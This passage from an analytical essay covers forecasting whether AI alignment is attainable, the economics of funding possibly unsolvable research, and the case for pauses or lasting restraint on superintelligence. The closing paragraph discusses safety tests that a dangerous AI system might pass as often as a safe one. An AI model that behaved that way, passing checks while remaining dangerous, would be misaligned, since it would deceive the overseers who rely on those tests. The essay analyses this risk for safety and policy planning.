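The result is very different for someone who thinks that perfect alignment is probably necessary. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the same theorem raises the total from 37% to 67%. Yampolskiy would put the first weight even higher and Yudkowsky would put it near zero, so they could accept the same proof and draw opposite conclusions.

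Both results assume that the theorem is no evidence about whether the weaker specifications are attainable. That is reasonable if the proof relies on a construction that rules out only perfection, such as a program that does the opposite of whatever a checker predicts. But suppose the forecaster learns only that perfect alignment is impossible, and not why. Any system that met the perfect specification would also meet the other two, so the 10% of cases in which no-catastrophe is unattainable all fall within the 50% in which perfect is unattainable. Learning that perfect is unattainable therefore raises the probability that no-catastrophe is too from 10% to 10/50, or 20%. The same reasoning raises the probability for low-harm to 40%.

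| Weights (perfect, low-harm, no-catastrophe) | Before the theorem | After, if the proof affects only perfection | After, if the reason is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 17% | 22% | 34% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 37% | 67% | 74% |

AI Impacts interviewers asked Christiano how much he would change his mind if he learned that AI built with current techniques was impossible to align. He said it would depend on exactly what he had learned and how. He thought that learning no perfectly scalable method exists would not necessarily be that bad, because developers might still succeed almost every time.

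A result about the weakest specification matters far more than one about the strictest. With the original weights, a proof that no-catastrophe is unattainable would raise the total probability of "never" to 100%, because the other two specifications would then be unattainable too. A method that achieved no-catastrophe would lower the total to 8%.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

A theorem should change a forecast only if the forecaster had not already allowed for it. Rice published his theorem in 1953, so anyone who knew it should already have put the chance of a perfect checker for all programs at zero. A new paper that applies the theorem to AI adds little unless it proves impossibility for a weaker specification. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that, among 44 impossibility results, most of those about the limits of deduction rest on the same kind of self-referential argument. The 44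 results should therefore not be counted as 44 separate reasons for pessimism.

Forecasters can also easily count failed attempts twice. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of "never" at 22% after accounting for the theorem, and then allows for 25 years of failed work on whichever specification safety needs. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, those years multiply the odds of "never" by 3.8 and raise its probability to 52%. If the forecaster then argues that the theorem must matter because nobody has found a way round it in 25 years, and multiplies the odds by 3.8 again, the probability reaches 80% with no new evidence. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the double counting raises the probability only from 26% to 31%.

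A forecaster could easily double-count Yampolskiy's remark that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable. The lack of such a proof is part of the same record of failure as the failed years, so a forecast that already includes those years shouldn't count it again. Nobody has proved that the no-catastrophe specification is unattainable either, which counts slightly against "never".

A theorem can also change which failures count in a forecast. If someone proves that perfect alignment is impossible, the years spent looking for it should not count as failures to achieve low-harm or no-catastrophe alignment, except where the work also aimed at those.

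## The value of further research on a problem that may be unsolvable

A funder deciding whether to pay for another year of work needs to know what a solution is worth, what the year will cost and how likely the problem is to be solvable. In the comments on the Global Priorities Project post that proposed the log-uniform form, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that if a problem is solvable with probability p, working on it is worth exactly p times what it would be worth if the problem were certainly solvable.

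Multiplying by p, the probability that the problem is solvable, gives the right expected benefit for a fixed piece of work but not the right net gain, because the funder pays the full cost whether or not a solution exists. Suppose a solution is worth 1,000 units of money, and a year's work costs 5 and has a 2% chance of finding a solution if one exists. The expected benefit is 20 if the problem is certainly solvable and 5 if p is 25%. After subtracting the cost, the net gain is 15 in the first case and zero in the second, whereas multiplying 15 by 25% would give 3.75.

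Over a longer project, the rule also leaves out the drop in p after each failed year, which means a sensible funder will stop at some point. It doesn't account for the possibility that the work may lead to a proof that the problem is impossible either, which can be valuable too.

A commenter on the same post raised the first point with the example of an engineer considering a competition to design a bridge. The engineer gives a 25% chance that any design can meet the conditions, and expects this to fall below 10% after working for some time A without success. The commenter thought the engineer should give up at about time A, and that the value of trying had to account for the work of finding out that the bridge was probably impossible. Cotton-Barratt found the end of the example hard to follow but thought the answer sounded qualitatively right. He added that people hardly need to calculate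 the update in practice, because today's best estimate of p is enough for today's decision. Today's estimate is enough for deciding about next year, but estimating how long the project will last or what it is worth as a whole requires the update.

### When to stop

Economists have studied this problem for decades. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models firms racing to make a discovery without knowing how hard it is. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models people who divide their effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one, which is either good and pays out at random times or worthless and never pays out. Until the risky option pays out, the odds that it is good shrink by the same proportion with each year of full effort, just as the odds that a problem is solvable do when the hazard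 is constant.

Research on a single problem is simpler because the prize comes only once. Let p be the current probability that the problem is solvable, L the yearly hazard if it is, V the value of a solution and c the yearly cost. Another year of work brings an average benefit of pLV, so work should continue while pLV exceeds c. It should stop when

p = c/(LV).

Looking one year ahead is enough. Every failed year lowers p, so if next year's work is not worth its cost, no later year's work will be. Discounting the future doesn't change the stopping point, because the rule compares costs and benefits that fall in the same year.

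With L = 0.02, V = 1,000 and c = 5, work stops when p falls to 5/20, or 0.25. If p starts at 0.8, the odds that the problem is solvable must fall from 4:1 to 1:3, a factor of 12. Since t years of failure divide the odds by e^(0.02t), this takes (ln 12)/0.02, or about 124 years. If p starts at 1, failure never lowers it, so the benefit stays at 20 a year and work never stops.

Under this plan, there is a 73% chance that someone solves the problem, a 20% chance that it is impossible, and a 7% chance that it is solvable but the funder gives up too soon. The project lasts 61 or 62 years on average and costs about 308, so its expected net value is 426. If the problem were certainly solvable, the net value would be 750, and multiplying that by the 80% chance that it is solvable gives 600. The expected net value is 426 rather than 600 mostly because the funder also pays for years of fruitless work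 when no solution exists.

The engineer's case fits the same rule after one correction. The commenter wrote that the expected time to find a design, if one is possible, is worth ten times the prize, which would mean the engineer should never start. If instead the prize is worth ten times the expected time, LV/c is 10 and the stopping point is p = 10%, as in the example. It takes ln 3, or about 1.1, times the expected time for p to fall from 25% to 10%, because that fall divides the odds by three.

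The 124-year figure assumes a constant hazard, but the hazard changes over time in all the elapsed-time priors. In the prior with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/50, the hazard also starts at 2% but falls each year, so work stops after about 150 years even if the problem is certainly solvable. If p starts at 0.8, work stops after 74 years, when p is still 0.61. The funder still thinks the problem is probably solvable but stops because the solution seems too far off. A decision to stop funding a problem is therefore poor evidence that anyone considers it impossible.

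Stopping need not be final either. If better tools raised L from 0.02 to 0.2, the stopping point would drop from 25% to 2.5%, and a funder who had stopped at 25% should start again and work for about another 13 years. Partial progress also matters, but a forecast based only on elapsed time ignores it. In Choi's model, a rival's success at an intermediate stage puts a firm behind but also suggests that the project may be easier than it seemed. A well-chosen partial result can therefore inform the forecast more than several more years of failure.

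In Keller and colleagues' model, people should persist longer than the one-off rule suggests, because a success brings further payoffs. Suppose a good new drug would do four times as well as the established one. A doctor who cared only about the next patient would try it only if p, the probability that it is good, were above 25%. But one success would show that the drug works, and every later patient could then have it. Counting those patients lowers the cut-off to 14% if the discount rate equals the rate at which a good drug produces successes. For a research problem, V should similarly include everything that the solution makes possible.

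Two health authorities that cooperate should keep experimenting until p falls to 10%, because each learns from the other's patients. If each acts for itself, it is tempted to let the other experiment, and in the symmetric equilibrium both stop at 14%, as a single authority would on its own. One-off prizes have a similar problem. Suppose the solution worth 1,000 would bring 200 to each of five countries. No single country would pay 5 a year for a 2% chance of 200, even if the problem were certain to be solvable, though together they should fund the research for 124 years.

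### The value of proving impossibility

Now suppose the same work can also prove that the problem is impossible. If no solution exists, each year has a 1% chance of producing such a proof, which is worth 300. This is the value of the better decisions people would make once they knew, such as switching to another goal. It excludes the money saved by ending the search, which the calculation counts separately by including no costs after the proof.

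The expected benefit of a year's work is now

0.02 × 1,000 × p + 0.01 × 300 × (1 − p) = 3 + 17p.

This equals the cost of 5 when p is 2/17, or about 0.12. The odds also fall more slowly, because the absence of a proof is some evidence that the problem can be solved. They now fall at 1% a year, the difference between the two hazards. Falling from 4 to 2/15, a factor of 30, takes (ln 30)/0.01, or about 340 years.

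The chance of finding a proof of impossibility therefore nearly triples the time for which the work is worthwhile, even though the proof is worth less than a third as much as a solution and is half as likely to be found in a given year. If the proof were worth more than 500, work would never stop, because even a funder certain that the problem was impossible would gain more than 5 a year by trying to prove it.

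The result assumes that the same work can produce either a solution or a proof that none exists. Sometimes that is reasonable, since people who try to build a thing often discover why it can't exist. But the geometers who tried to trisect angles for two thousand years were not working towards Wantzel's algebraic proof of impossibility. If a separate team has to look for the proof at a further cost of 5 a year, that team is never worth funding in this example, because its benefit stays below 3 a year.

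A cheaper team can be worthwhile from the first day, when a proof would save the most. With p at 0.8, a year spent trying to prove the problem impossible has a 0.2% chance of success. An immediate proof would be worth about 920, which is 300 plus the 124 years of search costs it would save. The year's work is therefore worth about 1.8, more than the cost of a small group at 1 a year.

Whoever finds such a proof may have little reason to publish it. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, modelled two firms that can each pursue two lines of research, one of them risky. A firm that hits a dead end gains if its rival keeps working on it. In the model, firms therefore keep dead ends secret and repeat each other's failures. They also abandon the risky line too early. A company that found that a popular method of aligning AI could not work might stay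 silent for the same reason. A public funder, who bears the cost of everyone's wasted effort, should value the proof more than the company does.

### A bad approach or a hard problem

The stopping rule treats every year of work as another attempt of the same kind. In practice, people try one approach after another, and when one fails they can't be sure whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this uncertainty.

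A researcher can pay to think up a new approach at any time, and divides a fixed amount of effort among the approaches already found. Each approach is either valid or flawed. Valid ones produce a solution at a steady rate, which is higher for an easy problem than for a hard one, and flawed ones never do. If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to give each approach the same amount of effort, then drop it for good and think up another.

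That changes when the difficulty is unknown. In one of Wu's examples, any given approach initially has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 1 per unit of time if the problem is hard and 2 if it is easy. The researcher works on the first approach for 1.06 units of time without success. By then, its chance of being valid has fallen to 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60%. The researcher then spends 1.06 units of time on a second approach, also without success.

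Now the problem is 69% likely to be hard, which partly explains why the first approach has failed so far. Its chance of being valid therefore rises to 43%, even though nobody has done any more work on it. Its expected rate of success hardly changes, from 0.518 to 0.516. The expected rate for a new approach falls more, from 1.05 to 0.98, and devising one takes resources. So the researcher goes back and splits time between the first two approaches until time 2.25, and only then devises a third. As the number of approaches grows, each gets more effort before the researcher looks for another.

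Whether "hard" includes "impossible" makes a large difference. If a hard problem can still be solved, however slowly, Wu proves that the researcher never stops devising new approaches until one succeeds. Long failure suggests that all the approaches so far were flawed. But work on a flawed approach fails whether the problem is hard or easy, so it gives no information about difficulty. The researcher's view of the problem therefore drifts back towards where it began, and at that point a new approach was worth paying for. If "hard" means impossible, the researcher devises only a limited number of approaches. (They keep working on those, because effort is free in this model and only ideas cost money. With a yearly cost they would stop eventually.)

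In the same model, failure provides limited evidence about q. Suppose each approach has a 10% chance of being valid if the problem is solvable. Then any one approach would fail forever 90% of the time even if a solution exists, so its failure can multiply the odds of "never" by at most 1/0.9, or 1.11. Raising q from 20% to 50% would take 14 such approaches. Researchers who have spent 25 years on two ideas have learned much less about whether their problem is solvable than researchers who have properly tested 14 in the same time, but a survival function based only on years doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

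Fields may also try too few approaches. When Wu adds to the model an investor who takes a share of the reward, the researcher still bears the whole cost of devising new ideas but gets only part of the benefit, and so spends too long on each idea. Grants and academic careers may have the same effect. However, the model assumes that all approaches look equally promising at the start, while researchers usually begin with the ones they think best. If they are good judges, early failures lower the chance of a solution more than these figures imply.

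### Dividing effort on alignment

Under the stopping rule, it almost never makes sense to give up on alignment. If a solution is worth a million times a year's research budget and L = 0.02, the stopping point is p = 0.005%. Starting from 80%, p would take more than 560 years of failure to fall that far. Even someone who finds the claimed impossibility proofs fairly convincing should want some work on solutions to continue.

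But c should include more than the money spent looking for a full solution. It should also include the value of what the researchers could otherwise do about the same danger. With that added, c may be nearly as large as the benefit, and the question becomes how to divide effort between the full solution and the other work.

The most obvious alternative is to work on a weaker goal. Suppose a full solution is worth 1,000 and is attainable with probability 80%, while a weaker form of alignment is worth 600 and is attainable with probability 90%. If L is 0.02 for both, a year's work has an expected value of 16 on the full solution and 10.8 on the weaker goal. After about 61 years of failure, the probability p that the full solution is attainable falls to 54%, and the weaker goal becomes the better choice. If a new theorem halves p at the outset, a year's work on the full solution is worth only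 8, so the weaker goal is better immediately. The example ignores what we would learn about the weaker goal from failing at the full solution, but that is probably not much if the two need different methods.

Partial success may lead people to take more risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. If a method cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 10%, and this persuaded a company to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, the method would have made people less safe. The figure of 600 for the weaker goal should allow for this.

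Work on impossibility is harder to value. A proof that perfect alignment is impossible would change few decisions, because few people expect perfection. A proof that even the weakest acceptable form is unattainable would be much harder to get but far more valuable, since it could persuade governments and companies not to build the systems. An informal argument could help a forecaster, but it would be less likely to change the plans of a company with billions of dollars at stake. The most useful impossibility research therefore targets weak specifications and particular designs, and even a failed attempt at such a proof may point researchers to a design that the proof does not cover.

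Restraint in building powerful systems reduces the harm from not having a solution. It doesn't find a solution or prove that none exists, so its value depends on q in a different way.

### Pauses and lasting restraint

In a July interview in Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that if superintelligence came later, people could prepare better and would have more time to solve the problems it poses. His co-author Thomas Larsen wanted its development to take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one year.

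Kokotajlo's second reason weakens as q rises. With L = 0.02, ten extra years of work have an 18% chance of finding a solution if one exists. The overall chance is 14.5% if p is 80% and 4.5% if p is 25%. If q is close to 1, a pause that ends on a fixed date probably only delays the same danger by ten years.

Still, preparing for the arrival of powerful AI is useful whatever q is. A pause also gives researchers more time to prove that the problem is unsolvable. If an unsolvable problem has a 1% chance per year of being proved unsolvable, a ten-year pause at p = 25% has a 7% chance of producing such a proof, which is higher than its chance of producing a solution. If researchers spend the pause on weaker goals, its value depends on the chance that those goals are attainable. A high q for the full problem is then a reason to change the research, and the pause may be as valuable as before.

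The value of a pause also depends on its timing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety work to go fastest after a system is ready but before anyone deploys it, because researchers can then study the system itself. He argues that it can make sense to hurry to that point and then pause. If he is right, L would be far above 0.02 for some weeks or months, and a short late pause could achieve more than a long early one. The plan requires the company that has just built the system to be willing to wait.

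The case for lasting restraint can strengthen as q rises. In the pessimistic scenario of Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and people must not develop or deploy very advanced AI. The forecasting question *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* quotes this scenario.

Bostrom's figures can be used to estimate roughly how high q has to be. He counts only the remaining years of people now alive. They have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies immediately. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching is therefore better by this count unless the chance of disaster exceeds 97%.

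His models of timing let the risk fall as safety work advances. To add q, suppose that launching is certain to kill everyone if alignment is impossible, and that otherwise the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Nobody finds out whether alignment is possible before the launch. The table gives the expected remaining years of life per person.

| q | Launch now | Launch after the best delay | Never launch |
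|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 774 (9 years' delay) | 40 |
| 50% | 350 | 391 (9 years' delay) | 40 |
| 90% | 70 | 86 (15 years' delay) | 40 |
| 98% | 14 | no delay beats never launching | 40 |

The gain from a temporary delay falls from 74 years of life to 41 and then to 16 as q rises. When q is 98%, the best choice is never to launch, which gains 26 years over launching now. A high q can therefore favor lasting restraint over a pause, but on these values only when it exceeds about 97%.

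That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a case where superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, and the switch then comes at a q of one third. It would also come earlier if the calculation counted the future generations that extinction would prevent, so 97% is too high for someone who gives them much weight. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately, and in an online discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said that concern for existing people may be one component of a more plausible overall view.

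The assumption that an unaligned system would kill everyone is also disputable. The argument for lasting restraint holds only if it is very likely both that even the weakest acceptable specification is unattainable and that imperfect systems would be catastrophic. Theorems about perfect alignment don't establish either claim.

Restraint may also fail. Suppose q is 98% and a ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, after which somebody launches at once. The ban would then give people about 28 expected years of life, fewer than the 40 from a permanent ban but twice the 14 from launching now. The chance of collapse therefore weakens the case for restraint but doesn't defeat it, although this calculation leaves out the costs of enforcement.

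A mistake in either direction could do great harm. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, and a permanent ban would give up whatever a successful system could have done to reduce them. A ban that ends when someone demonstrates a solution avoids much of this loss, provided that research continues. Such a ban is temporary if a solution is near and lasting if there is none, so governments could agree to it without first agreeing on q.

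Such a ban needs a reliable way to recognise a solution. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. If a system is equally likely to have a 1% or a 99% risk of catastrophe, passing one test lowers the chance that it is the dangerous kind from 50% to 1%. But Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If a dangerous system passes the test as often as a safe one, a pass leaves the chance that it is dangerous at 50%.
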